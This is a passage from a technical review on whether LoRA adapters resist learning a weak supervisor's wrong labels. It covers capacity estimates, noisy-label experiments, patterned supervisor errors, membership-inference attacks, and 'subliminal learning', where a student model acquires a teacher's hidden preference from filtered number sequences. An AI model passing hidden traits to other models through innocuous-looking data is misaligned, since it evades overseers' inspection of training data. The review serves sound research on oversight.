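These adapters seem to have hit a limit well before reaching their capacity in bits. A Llama 3 token can carry at most about 17 bits, so 20,000 tokens hold at most 340,000 bits. A rank-2 adapter on only the query and value matrices of Llama 3.1 8B would have about 850,000 weights, enough to store those facts even at 0.53 bits per weight. Another experiment by Back and colleagues suggests that the number of weights wasn't the limit. With a 64,000-token phone book, one large adapter failed, but several small adapters with the same total number of weights stayed accurate when each stored part of the book and the researchers always switched on the right one.

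Back and colleagues found that adapters stored the most facts per weight at low ranks, but Tan and colleagues found that storage per weight rose with rank. The results may differ because Tan and colleagues trained for up to 256,000 steps and counted partly stored sequences, while Back and colleagues measured how many facts an adapter could hold before its recall dropped below a threshold. If so, facts interfere with one another during ordinary training long before the adapter is full. This could also make wrong labels harder to memorize, but it doesn't give developers a sharp limit they could calculate from the rank.

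### Memorized text

In related work, privacy researchers study whether someone could recover a model's training text after fine-tuning. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on about 2,900 short medical reports and tested whether an attacker could tell which reports the model had trained on. The attack compares the probabilities that the fine-tuned and base models assign to each report. The attack's score is the chance that it ranks a random training report above a random unseen one, so guessing scores 0.5.

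A rank-1 adapter on the value matrices alone scored 0.80 after three passes through the data, and a rank-4 adapter scored 0.83. On the query matrices, rank 1 scored 0.68 and rank 4 scored 0.72. When one report appeared 16 times in the training data, a model with a rank-1 adapter on the attention output matrices could complete the report word for word from its first half if it always picked the most likely next word. When it sampled more randomly, it reproduced about a fifth of the second half.

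With adapters on all four attention matrices, the score stopped improving at about rank 50. Savine considers whether the adapter had more weights than the data required, but rejects this because its 52 million weights are far fewer than the 558 million numbers in the model's internal representation of the reports. The 558 million figure greatly overstates the information in the text. The reports contain about 110,000 tokens of at most 15 bits each, or at most 1.7 million bits in total. Even at 0.53 bits per weight, a rank-50 adapter can store over 15 times as much. The leveling off is therefore poor evidence of a limit on what an adapter can memorize. Savine's preferred explanation, that the needed change has a low rank, is also possible.

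Wang and Li (2025) report the most favorable result for LoRA in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, generated 1,000 texts from each model without a prompt, and ran a plagiarism detector on them. After full fine-tuning, more than half of the smallest model's texts paraphrased the training data when every training text appeared 20 times. With rank-16 adapters, the rate stayed near zero at every level of repetition and every model size, up to 1.5 billion weights.

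However, Wang and Li used the same learning rate for every method, and Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times that for full fine-tuning. The shared rate was probably too low for the adapters or too high for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also scored highest on the task. A model that doesn't produce a training text unprompted may still have stored it, as Savine's half-finished report shows.

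Tests of LoRA's settings suggest that rank isn't the main control on memorization. On Llama 3.2 1B, doubling α from 16 to 32 at rank 16 made the model worse on test data, and a few of its outputs became close copies of training text. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the adapter during training, reduced the copying with little loss of quality.

### What ordinary training stores

Tan and colleagues also tested how much of an adapter's capacity ordinary fine-tuning uses. They trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million weights on 2,000 three-digit additions. After three passes through the examples, the model got about 95% of new additions right. The adapter had stored only about 193 bits specific to its training examples, less than a tenth of a bit per example, because answers that follow from a rule need almost no separate storage.

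In another task, the same kind of adapter learned to read a field from a personnel record. The team hid a few secrets in the training data, such as a random two-digit code for a made-up user, which the model could produce only from memory. The adapter stored 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in a two-digit code that appeared four times in the data, or 12 times over three passes. It stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit code that appeared once, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times.

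With reinforcement learning, the same adapter memorized none of the secrets, because the model almost never guessed them and so was almost never rewarded. The adapter had the same capacity in both cases, so the training method made the difference. Weak-to-strong training usually resembles the first case, since the student trains directly on the supervisor's answers.

After three exposures to an eight-digit code, the adapter had stored more information than a single yes/no label contains. Isolated wrong labels are probably harder to store than these secrets, because each secret had a distinctive question, while a mislabeled email may look much like correctly labeled ones. But the adapter clearly has room for exceptions, and whether it learns them depends heavily on how often they appear and how long training lasts.

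## How adapters learn from datasets with random label errors

An adapter of ordinary size can store thousands of wrong labels, so premise 1 depends on whether training makes it do so. To test this, researchers replace a known share of the labels in a reliable dataset with random wrong ones and train on the result. Because they know which labels they changed, they can count how many of the wrong ones the model repeats. They also test the model on questions whose labels are still correct.

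### LoRA against full fine-tuning on BERT

*Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2024) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, bottleneck adapters, bias-only training and prompt tuning on BERT, a language model with about 110 million weights. The LoRA adapters had rank 4 and were applied to the query and value matrices. One dataset, SST-5, contains sentences from film reviews labelled with five grades of sentiment, and another, BANKING77, contains bank customers' questions labelled with 77 topics. The researchers made 20%, 40% or 60% of the training labels wrong at random and trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data). They chose a learning rate for each method, from a range ten times higher for the restricted updates than for full fine-tuning.

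Peak accuracy in the table is the best test score at any point in training, and late accuracy is the average over the last few epochs.

| Dataset, wrong labels | Full fine-tuning, peak | Full fine-tuning, late | LoRA, peak | LoRA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, 20% | 51.3% | 47.0% | 52.0% | 49.5% |
| SST-5, 60% | 47.9% | 35.5% | 48.2% | 46.1% |
| BANKING77, 20% | 88.8% | 83.4% | 89.2% | 88.3% |
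| BANKING77, 60% | 78.2% | 58.5% | 81.9% | 77.5% |

LoRA and full fine-tuning reach similar peaks, except on BANKING77 with 60% wrong labels. Most of LoRA's advantage comes after the peak. On SST-5 with 60% wrong labels, full fine-tuning lost 12.4 points after its peak and LoRA lost 2.1. A developer who could stop full fine-tuning at its peak would therefore get much of the same benefit.

Kim and colleagues also tracked the training loss separately for correct and wrong labels. With restricted updates, the loss on wrong labels stayed higher, so these methods memorized fewer of them. But the loss on correct labels also stayed well above the level the same methods reached on a dataset with no wrong labels. The team concludes that adapters' limited capacity protects them from wrong labels but also makes them more prone to interference when they learn from correct ones.

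Some of that second effect would appear even in an ideal student. If 60% of SST-5 labels are wrong and spread evenly over the other four grades, a sentence has a 40% chance of being labeled with its true grade and a 15% chance of being labeled with each of the others. A student that learned these probabilities and memorized no labels would give the true grade a probability of 0.4. It would pick the right grade every time, but its loss on a correctly labeled sentence would be −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92. A student that memorized every label would have a loss near zero on the same sentence.

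The adapters probably could have learned more, though, because a method called CleaR (short for Clean Routing) raised their accuracy. CleaR uses each example's training loss to estimate the probability that its label is correct, since models tend to fit correct labels first. It then randomly switches the adapter on or off in each layer, keeping it on more often when the label looks correct. On SST-5 with 60% wrong labels, CleaR raised LoRA's peak accuracy from 48.2% to 50.0%, and on BANKING77 it raised accuracy late in training from 77.5% to 83.5%. In a separate test with bottleneck adapters, switching them on and off without regard to the labels hardly helped.

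Limited capacity probably doesn't explain the SST-5 results. The dataset has 8,544 training sentences, each labeled with one of five grades. A label carries at most 2.32 bits, so all the labels together hold less than 20,000 bits. The adapters on BERT's 24 query and value matrices have 24 × 4 × (768 + 768) = 147,456 weights. Storing all the labels would take about 0.13 bits per weight, a quarter of the lowest density that Tan and colleagues measured when they filled adapters with random text.

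LoRA does not always resist random errors either. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports an experiment that trained Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, to classify reviews as positive or negative, using LoRA on top of frozen weights stored at low precision. Its accuracy was 94.4% with correct labels, 90.7% with 20% of labels flipped, 81.6% with 30% and 57.7% with 40%. Most labels are still correct at 40%, so a student that learned only the majority pattern would have lost little accuracy. Llama-2-7B, trained in the same way, still scored 85.1% at 40%.

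### A sweep from rank 1 to beyond full rank

The BERT experiments used a single LoRA rank. In the October preprint *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, Ma (2026) varied only the rank. The main experiments use DeiT-Tiny, a small vision model pretrained on labeled photographs, and 5,000 images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. A random 20% of the labels (1,000) are wrong. The adapters are applied to the attention matrices of the last six layers, and a new output layer is always trained with them.

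Ma compares each rank with dense training, which changes every entry of the same attention matrices but, unlike full fine-tuning, leaves the rest of the model frozen. The main measure is test loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true category. A loss that is lower by 0.40 means that the geometric mean of p is about 1.5 times as high.

| What trains besides the output layer | Training labels fitted | Test loss | Test accuracy |
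|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.5% | 1.709 | 57.1% |
| Rank 1 | 74.6% | 1.571 | 60.4% |
| Rank 8 | 88.7% | 1.743 | 57.1% |
| Rank 16 | 98.0% | 1.920 | 54.6% |
| Rank 24 | 99.9% | 2.001 | 53.7% |
| Rank 64 | 100% | 2.102 | 53.9% |
| Rank 192 | 100% | 2.069 | 55.4% |
| Rank 768 | 100% | 1.953 | 57.5% |

Only 80% of the training labels are correct, so a model that fits more than 80% of them has learned some wrong ones. At rank 8, the model has learned at least 435 of the 1,000 wrong labels. Interpolation, which Ma defines as fitting 99% of the training labels, begins between ranks 16 and 24, and the test loss rises steeply as the rank increases toward that range.

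The number of weights doesn't predict where this happens. The output layer alone has 19,300 weights for 5,000 examples, enough by a simple count to fit them all, but it fits only two thirds. The test loss is worst at rank 64, well after interpolation. It then falls slowly as rank increases, but no adapter past that peak matched dense training while using fewer weights.

Rank 1 had a test loss 0.40 lower than dense training on DeiT-Tiny and 0.27 lower on the similar ViT-Tiny. On Swin-Tiny, another small vision model, its loss was 0.07 lower when each method used its own best learning rate. On DeiT-Small, dense training had a loss 0.07 lower at a shared learning rate. Rank 1 did slightly better there when each method used its own rate, but only on the three runs used to choose those rates, so Ma counts rank 1 as better on three of the four models.

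Part of rank 1's advantage is unrelated to wrong labels. Rank 1 had the lowest test loss of all the ranks even when every DeiT-Tiny label was correct, and this remained true as the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 60%. With only 5,000 images, a very small update may be a good choice.

Early stopping removes much of the remaining difference, as it did with BERT. Ma used 1,000 held-out, correctly labeled images to choose a learning rate, weight decay and stopping point for each rank. The gap between the best and worst ranks shrank from 0.53 to 0.16. The high-rank adapters did best after about three epochs and the rank-1 adapter after about twelve, and none of the chosen models had reached interpolation. Rank 1 was still the best, but the comparison did not include dense training.

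The result changes with a larger language model. Ma trained Qwen2.5-7B to sort 5,000 AG News stories into four topics, again with 20% of the labels wrong. Dense training had a lower test loss than LoRA at all eleven ranks, from 1 to 3,584. Although it fitted every wrong label, its test loss was 0.422 and its accuracy 87.2%. The rank-1 adapter fitted 80.7% of the training labels, about what a student would fit if it learned only the correct ones, but its test loss was 0.483 and its accuracy 85.8%. The highest ranks were slightly more accurate than dense training, though, with 87.8% at rank 1,792.

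This result is a problem for the anchoring argument, because Qwen2.5-7B is the most capable model in the sweep and so the closest to a strong student. Apparently a model can store wrong labels as exceptions without much effect on its other answers. However, Ma tried only one learning rate for the lowest ranks on this model, and rank 1 improved the loss by just 0.011 over training the output layer alone. The rank-1 adapter may have resisted the wrong labels because it had learned very little.

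### Shared patterns before single exceptions

CleaR relies on models fitting correct labels before wrong ones. To see why they do, suppose 100 phishing emails all contain the same kind of link. Ninety are labeled "phishing" and ten are mislabeled "safe". The model has one weight for the link and one for each email's own peculiarities, such as an odd turn of phrase.

In the simplest yes/no classifier, each email pushes on the weights of its features by the difference between its label (1 for phishing, 0 for safe) and the predicted probability p of phishing. At the start, p is 0.5 for every email. The ninety correctly labeled emails push the link weight up by 0.5 each and the ten mislabeled ones push it down by 0.5 each, for a net push of 45 − 5 = 40. Each email's own weight gets a push of only 0.5, so the initial push on the link weight is 80 times as large as the push on any mislabeled email's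 own weight.

The link weight stops moving when p reaches 0.9, because the upward push (90 × 0.1 = 9) then equals the downward push (10 × 0.9 = 9). At that point, each mislabeled email pushes its own weight by 0.9, nine times as hard as a correctly labeled one. If training continues, the model memorizes the mislabeled emails. The loss on each of them rises from −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 to −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 while the model learns the link, and falls only once the model starts to memorize that email.

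Adam would even this out somewhat because it rescales the step for each weight. But real networks don't have a separate weight for every email, so they still tend to first learn patterns that many examples share.

Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, another single-author preprint, followed the loss on individual examples in this way. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. About 1,500 of the examples from one dataset have labels from 100 people each, so Steele could measure how much people disagreed by the entropy of their answers:

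H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of people who chose each answer. A split of 95 to 5 gives 0.20, and a split of 60, 30 and 10 gives 0.90. Steele calls an example clean below 0.4 and contested from 0.7 upward. The training label is always the majority's choice.

Steele trained six models, with 66 million to 3 billion weights, using LoRA at ranks 4 and 16. In all six, the loss on clean examples mostly fell over five epochs, while the loss on contested examples rose. When Steele fully fine-tuned the four smaller models, the loss fell for both groups. Steele attributes the difference to the rank constraint, arguing that a low-rank adapter cannot fit both groups and so specializes in the examples that people agree on.

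Slow learning explains the results at least as well as limited capacity does. The rise in loss on contested examples looks like the first stage of the email example, before memorization starts, and the adapters may not have got past that stage. Steele used the same learning rate, 0.00002, for LoRA and full fine-tuning, although adapters usually need a higher one. RoBERTa, one of the four models, reached 54% to 60% accuracy at rank 4 and 67% to 69% with full fine-tuning. On the largest model, a version of Qwen with 3 billion weights, the loss on contested examples rose by 0.10 at rank 4 and by 0.13 at rank 16. If limited capacity had caused the rise, quadrupling the rank should have made it smaller.

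Contested examples are also not necessarily mislabeled, since the majority may well be right. Steele replaced the labels of 30% or 60% of the clean examples with random ones, and the model learned those examples slightly more slowly. The average loss over training rose from 0.719 to 0.726 at 30% and 0.728 at 60%, a change too small to conclude much from.

### The timing theorem

*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, also a single-author preprint by Steele, turns the order of learning into a theorem. It treats training as a smooth process close to the starting point, where the model behaves almost linearly. Correct examples push in a few shared directions, and the theorem measures the strength of these directions by σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ. Wrong labels push in many unrelated directions. The switch from learning patterns to memorizing errors comes at around

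t* ∝ ln(1/η) / (γσᵣ)

where η is the share of wrong labels and γ is the learning rate. Before t*/2, training mostly reduces the loss on correct labels, and after 2t* it mostly fits the wrong ones. Going from 10% wrong labels to 30% cuts ln(1/η) from 2.30 to 1.20, so memorization starts about twice as early. A tenfold higher learning rate brings it forward tenfold.

In the preprint, Steele also claims that a lower rank delays memorization, but the formula implies the reverse. Suppose the strengths are 8, 4, 2 and 1. A rank-2 adapter has σᵣ = 4 and a rank-4 adapter has σᵣ = 1, so t* comes four times later at rank 4. In his experiments on AG News, memorization did start sooner at higher ranks, so the measurements support his claim, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

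### How much should wrong labels lower the rank?

A second theorem in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* concerns the best rank. For a squared loss, it splits the expected error into three terms:

error ≈ C₁r^(−2α) + C₂rd/n + C₂ηrd/n

The first term is what a rank-r update can't represent of the true task. It shrinks as the rank grows, faster if α is large. The second is the error from having only n examples to set roughly rd weights, where d is the width of the matrix. The third is the extra error from wrong labels, which the proof asserts rather than derives. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the best rank:

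r* = [2αC₁n / (C₂(1 + η)d)]^(1/(2α+1))

More wrong labels lower the best rank only slightly. The best rank depends on the share of wrong labels, η, only through a root of 1 + η, and 1 + η can't exceed 2. At α = 1, 30% wrong labels divide the best rank by the cube root of 1.3, about 1.09, which lowers it by roughly 8%. If rank 8 is best for correct labels, the best rank falls to about 7. At α = 2 the drop is 5%.

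In a sweep on AG News with 30% wrong labels, the best rank was about 8. Steele presents this as consistent with the formula, but a sweep at one noise level and one dataset size can't show how the best rank depends on either.

Ma works out a simpler case in which noise matters much more. The task is linear regression with p weights, and the pretrained weights differ from the true ones by an error vector δ. Training can move the weights only along k random directions, using n examples with noise of variance σ². For k below n − 1, the expected error after training is

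R(k) = v + (σ² + v) × k/(n − k − 1), with v = ‖δ‖²(1 − k/p)

Here v is the part of the pretrained error that lies outside the k directions, and the rest is mostly damage from fitting noise. With p = 2,000, n = 200 and σ² = 1, a good pretrained model with ‖δ‖² = 0.25 has an error of 0.25 without any training, 0.31 with 10 directions and 1.49 with 100. The error falls back to 0.34 if all 2,000 weights can change. For a poor pretrained model with ‖δ‖² = 4, training all the weights lowers the error from 4 to 3.71. Training all the weights breaks even at ‖δ‖² ≈ 1.11.

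The case for a tiny update is strongest when the pretrained model's error is small relative to the label noise. This fits the anchoring argument, which relies on a student that knows the task. But it doesn't explain why dense training did better on Qwen2.5-7B, presumably the best prepared of Ma's models. The random directions are one possible reason, because a real adapter learns which directions to use.

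### Experiments with two ranks

To test the theory, *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* introduces a method called RACT. It trains a rank-4 and a rank-16 adapter on the same data and flags an example as mislabeled if the rank-16 adapter fits its label much better. On AG News with 30% wrong labels, RACT found about 91% of the mislabeled examples, and about 91% of the examples it flagged were mislabeled. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it found only 60%. RACT's final accuracy on AG News was 91.46%, compared with 91.53% for ordinary training, so finding the wrong labels didn't make the model more accurate.

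These experiments leave large gaps:

- They include no full fine-tuning for comparison, so they can't show that LoRA resists wrong labels better. Steele leaves that to future work.
- The models are small. The text model is DistilBERT, with 66 million weights, and the image model is a three-layer network that got fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 test images right.
- The learning rate for text was 0.00002, at least five times lower than any rate Kim and colleagues tried for LoRA. Slow training by itself would make an adapter look resistant.
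- The reference list gives the CleaR paper the wrong title and the wrong authors, which suggests that nobody checked the references carefully.

RACT's guarantee also requires the wrong labels to far outnumber the rank-4 adapter's degrees of freedom and fall far short of the rank-16 adapter's. Steele doesn't state how many examples he used, but 30% of AG News's 120,000 training examples would be 36,000 wrong labels. A rank-4 adapter on a 768 × 768 matrix has 4 × (768 + 768 − 4) = 6,128 degrees of freedom, well below 36,000. But DistilBERT has 12 query and value matrices, and their rank-4 adapters together have 73,536 degrees of freedom, about twice the number of wrong labels, so the condition fails. It also fails if only one matrix counts, because a rank-16 adapter on that matrix has 24,320 degrees of freedom, fewer than the number of wrong labels. With a smaller sample of AG News, the combined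 degrees of freedom of the rank-4 adapters would exceed the number of wrong labels by an even larger factor.

Recording which 36,000 labels are wrong, and which of the other three topics each was given, takes about 163,000 bits. The rank-4 adapters have 73,728 weights, so they would have to store 2.2 bits per weight, more than Tan and colleagues got from attention adapters. At rank 32, 0.28 bits per weight would be enough. If Steele used the full dataset, his rank-4 adapters may have been too small to memorize the wrong labels. This is the only experiment here where that explanation is plausible.

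### Slow learning or too little room

We can tell the two explanations apart by keeping the rank fixed and changing only how fast or how long the adapter trains. If the adapter lacks the capacity to fit the wrong labels, more training won't help. Ma didn't design the sweep for this test, but it includes three such comparisons, all with 5,000 images and 20% wrong labels.

| Model and rank | Slower or shorter training | Labels fitted | Faster or longer training | Labels fitted |
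|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny, rank 8 | 40 epochs | 88.7% | 80 epochs | at least 99% |
| DeiT-Small, rank 1 | learning rate 0.00025 | 77% | learning rate 0.0005 | 91.7% |
| Swin-Tiny, rank 1 | learning rate 0.0001 | 72% | learning rate 0.0005 | 99.2% |

In the last case, a rank-1 adapter and the output layer missed at most 40 labels out of 5,000, so they had learned at least 960 of the 1,000 wrong ones. The output layer alone fitted 77.5%. With a learning rate five times lower, the same adapter, with the same capacity, did not learn most of the wrong labels and had a lower test loss, 1.17 instead of 1.35.

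A low-rank adapter can even do worse than a high-rank one if it trains fast. In another of Ma's tests on DeiT-Tiny, the usual scaling factor α/r multiplied the adapter's correction by 2 at rank 8 and by about 1/12 at rank 192. After 160 epochs, the test loss was 3.00 at rank 8 and 2.69 at rank 192. Across 175 DeiT-Tiny runs, a model's training loss on the noisy labels predicted its test loss much better than its adapter rank did (rank correlations with test loss of −0.86 and 0.40).

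Rank probably still affects memorization by changing how fast the adapter learns. In Ma's main sweep, the correction was not scaled down as rank increased. A rank-r adapter's output is a sum of r terms that all grow at about the same learning rate, so the output changes faster when there are more terms. That would explain why higher ranks fit the wrong labels sooner in a fixed number of epochs, even if the lower ranks still had capacity left.

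The adapter's factored form also affects training, apart from the rank limit. At rank 192, an adapter on DeiT-Tiny can make every change that dense training can, but its final test loss was still about 0.10 higher. When Ma held the adapter's factor A fixed and adjusted the optimizer so that each step acted directly on the weight matrix, the difference fell to 0.003 or less. The original gap therefore came from the path that training took, not from a limit on the solutions it could reach.

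The resistance in these experiments therefore comes mostly from slow learning, and premise 1 holds only while training is slow or short enough. Raising the learning rate to where LoRA learns best removes some of that resistance. For weak supervision, LoRA's main practical advantage over full fine-tuning may be that its performance falls more slowly after its peak. Without correct labels, a developer can't tell when to stop training. In the BERT experiments with 60% of labels wrong, LoRA lost 2 to 4 points when training stopped late, while full fine-tuning lost 12 to 20.

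## When the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern

In the experiments where LoRA resisted wrong labels, researchers had mostly inserted the errors at random, and random errors are the hardest kind to learn. But a weak supervisor is itself a trained model, and it tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of text. A student can learn such a pattern almost as easily as it learns the task. This casts doubt on Premise 2 of the anchoring argument, which is that a weak supervisor's errors are largely random.

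### Three supervisors with the same accuracy

Suppose three weak supervisors each sort 20,000 film reviews into positive and negative, and each gets 2,000 of them wrong.

- The random supervisor reverses the right answer on 2,000 reviews picked by lottery.
- The length supervisor reverses the right answer on every review of more than 600 words, which is one review in ten.
- The negation supervisor skips the word "not", so it takes "not a good film" as praise. One review in ten hinges on a "not".

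Suppose also that the student could judge all the reviews correctly before training. To copy the random supervisor, it has to store which 2,000 answers to reverse, which takes about 9,400 bits. To copy the length supervisor, it only needs a rule to reverse the answer if the review has more than 600 words. Picking length out of a million features takes log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 bits, and picking the cutoff out of 1,000 possible ones takes another 10. The negation rule needs only the 20 bits to pick the feature to ignore.

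| Reviews labeled | Wrong labels | Bits to copy the random errors | Bits for the length rule | Bits for the negation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 9,400 | 30 | 20 |
| 200,000 | 20,000 | 94,000 | 30 | 20 |
| 2,000,000 | 200,000 | 940,000 | 30 | 20 |

These counts assume that the student already represents length and negation. If it doesn't, it has to learn the feature first, but the capacity this takes doesn't grow with the number of wrong labels either. So as a developer lowers the rank, the adapter loses the capacity to fit random errors long before it loses the capacity to learn the rules, and an adapter too small for a 30-bit rule could hardly learn a task.

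The rules also need few directions. If the first number in the two-number layer from the phishing example measures how strongly a "not" reverses the praise in a review, then the update −uuᵀ, with u = (1, 0), sets that number to zero for every review. This is a rank-one change, half the size of the one that reversed the phishing feature. The length rule is slightly harder, because the student has to swap positive and negative only for long reviews. No single linear layer can do that, but a network with nonlinear layers can.

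Slow learning, which accounts for most of LoRA's resistance to random errors, also protects less against errors that follow a pattern. In the earlier example, ten of 100 phishing emails were mislabeled "safe", and each could push only on the weight for its own peculiarities. Now suppose those ten emails, and no others, mention the same bank. Once the model has learned the link and predicts phishing with probability 0.9, each mislabeled email pushes by 0.9 on both its own weight and the bank's. The bank's weight gets a total push of 9, ten times the push on any single email's weight. With 1,500 such emails the ratio would be 1,500, so the model would learn the bank error long before it could memorize the emails one by one.

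### Only patterns carry over to new inputs

Now let all three students fit their training labels perfectly and then judge 10,000 new reviews. The random supervisor's student has stored exceptions, but none of them apply to the new reviews. If storing them did no other damage, it gets every review right and has a PGR of 1. The length supervisor's student gets the 1,000 long reviews wrong and scores 90%, the same as its supervisor, so its PGR is 0. The negation supervisor's student also scores 90%. If a student repeats a share c of its supervisor's errors on new inputs and makes no other mistakes, and the strong ceiling is 100%, then

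PGR = 1 − c

EleutherAI points out that a student with a PGR of 0 has not necessarily overfitted to individual data points, because researchers compute PGR on a separate test set. A copied error lowers PGR directly only if the student repeats it on an input it never trained on. Memorized examples lower PGR only indirectly, by damaging other answers, as happened late in training in the BERT experiments. An adapter with no room to memorize exceptions could therefore still have a PGR of 0.

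### How far real students copy

A weak supervisor's training involves chance, such as the random starting weights and the choice of examples. Once its weights are fixed, it computes each label from the text alone, so the same text always gets the same label. Similar texts usually get similar labels.

A pattern in the supervisor's errors doesn't guarantee that a student can copy them. That depends on whether the student can easily compute whatever causes the errors. If a supervisor failed whenever a text's character count was a multiple of ten, its errors would follow a simple rule, but a language model would probably struggle to find that rule from examples. A small language model might make errors because it relies on single words, loses track of long inputs or lacks a fact, and a larger model trained on similar text can probably recognize many of the inputs that cause these errors.

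Burns and colleagues compared errors a student could copy exactly with random errors, using a set of science questions and linear classifiers on the internal features of a mid-sized model. The weak supervisors used only some of the features. The student used those and more, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly. It was barely more accurate than its supervisors, and its answers matched theirs much more often than theirs were correct. The team then trained the student on labels of the same accuracy, made by flipping correct labels at random, and it became far more accurate than those labels.

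A third version combined the two. The team randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. Training had removed the random errors and kept the patterned ones.

On larger language tasks, Burns and colleagues built several sets of labels with the same number of errors as a real weak model's labels. In one set the errors were random, in another they fell on the longest prompts, and in others they depended on how confident the strong ceiling was. The student's performance varied widely between sets. With random errors, the student often improved throughout training. With errors on the longest prompts, it soon started copying them. The results with the real weak model's labels fell in between, as the student improved at first but later learned the errors.

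A pattern that was even easier to copy removed almost all of the benefit. The team added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student could match the supervisor by repeating a word from the prompt. Average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks.

One result partly supports premise 2. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students agreed with the supervisor's wrong answers less often than smaller students did, even though the larger students had more capacity and trained without early stopping. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when data are limited. Some of the supervisor's errors may therefore be close to random for a much stronger student, at least until students get better at predicting their supervisors.

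An extra loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, including those that contradict the weak labels, did reduce copying. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. When the prompt included the supervisor's answer, the average PGR with the same term was only 4.6%. Adding random noise to the weak labels also made students copy less, especially early in training, but it didn't make them more accurate.

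### Errors the student can represent

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, put the difference between copied and uncopied errors into a formula. They treat a supervisor's errors over all possible inputs as one vector, e. The student can represent only some functions of the input, so e splits into a part Pe that the student can represent and a part Qe that it can't. For squared error,

supervisor's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

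student's error = A + ‖Pe‖²

where A is the error the student would make even with correct labels. The student inherits Pe in full and filters out Qe.

In their example, two supervisors both have an error of 5, but one student has an error of 3 and the other 6. The formula gives these numbers if each supervisor's error splits into parts of size 4 and 1, and A is 2. A student that can't represent the large part has an error of 2 + 1 = 3 and beats its supervisor, while one that can has an error of 2 + 4 = 6 and does worse.

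By this account, a student that can represent length or negation inherits those errors completely. The theory covers a learner whose options are fixed before it sees any labels, such as a linear classifier on frozen features, so it doesn't show that a low rank helps by shrinking the set of functions the student can represent. A LoRA adapter finds its directions during training and favors those that reduce the loss most, and a rule that explains a tenth of the labels reduces the loss a lot.

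Li and Cai ran only synthetic experiments. In one, they ranked supervisors by accuracy and by how useful they were to a student. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when the errors had structure. They leave open whether accuracy predicts usefulness as poorly for real models.

### Subliminal learning

The most direct evidence on how LoRA handles a hidden pattern comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. In the standard experiment, researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often answers "cat", although the word never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

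The usual explanations are that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, and that a student can reproduce those choices by acquiring the teacher's preference. That preference then shows up in answers unrelated to numbers. The experiment therefore tests whether a student learns a pattern across its labels and applies it to new inputs, as the length supervisor's student does.

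Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that restricted updates strengthen this effect. They should weaken it if they keep a student close to its base model in the way the anchoring argument needs. The team used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, as both teacher and student, and trained the student on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats. The fully fine-tuned student named cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for the student with a rank-1 adapter. The preference weakened steadily as the rank rose from 1 to 256. The same happened with owls, dogs and dolphins.

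The team suspected that regularization in general was responsible, so they tested weight penalties on high-rank adapters. The L2 penalty is ordinary weight decay, which shrinks each entry of A and B by a fixed percentage after every training step. The L1 penalty instead moves each entry toward zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. These runs used only 10,000 sequences, too few for a high-rank adapter to learn the preference without a penalty.

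| Adapter | Penalty | Names cat | Effective rank of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 8 | None | 62% | 4.3 |
| Rank 128 | None | 0% | 36.6 |
| Rank 128 | L2 | 78% | 1.4 |
| Rank 128 | L1 | 80% | 21.0 |
| Rank 256 | L2 | 79% | 1.6 |
| Rank 256 | L1 | 71% | 44.8 |

Each row comes from a single run, but the differences are large, and the team found the same pattern over three runs of each penalty. The L2 penalty reduced a rank-128 update to little more than one direction, and that direction encoded the preference. This fits the result in *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* that weight decay on A and B penalizes the sum of the update's singular values. The penalties were strong, and at the team's learning rates the L2 settings shrank each entry by 0.05% to 20% per step early in training.

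More training data, like a lower rank, made students more likely to acquire the preference for cats. With 10,000 sequences, only the lowest ranks acquired it. With 500,000, every rank did, and so did the fully fine-tuned student. To check that this wasn't just a result of longer training, the team repeated the 10,000 sequences 40 times, for about 6,000 steps. The students could reproduce the sequences within a few passes, but high-rank adapters still showed much less preference for cats than those trained for about 800 steps, or two passes, on 25,800 different sequences.

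Feng and colleagues explain this with the same comparison that separates the random supervisor from the length supervisor. Memorizing sequences takes a larger update with every new sequence, while a preference that explains all of them takes the same size of update however many there are. Limiting the update or adding data therefore makes the preference the easier way to fit the numbers. This is a hypothesis, and they call their tests of it preliminary.

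In one of those tests, the teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Students learned this habit best at ranks 3 to 8 and less well at ranks 1 and 2, probably because the habit requires about three directions. So a rank can be too low to carry a pattern, and how low depends on the pattern. Full fine-tuning didn't transfer the habit at any learning rate the team tried.

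### Other kinds of hidden influence

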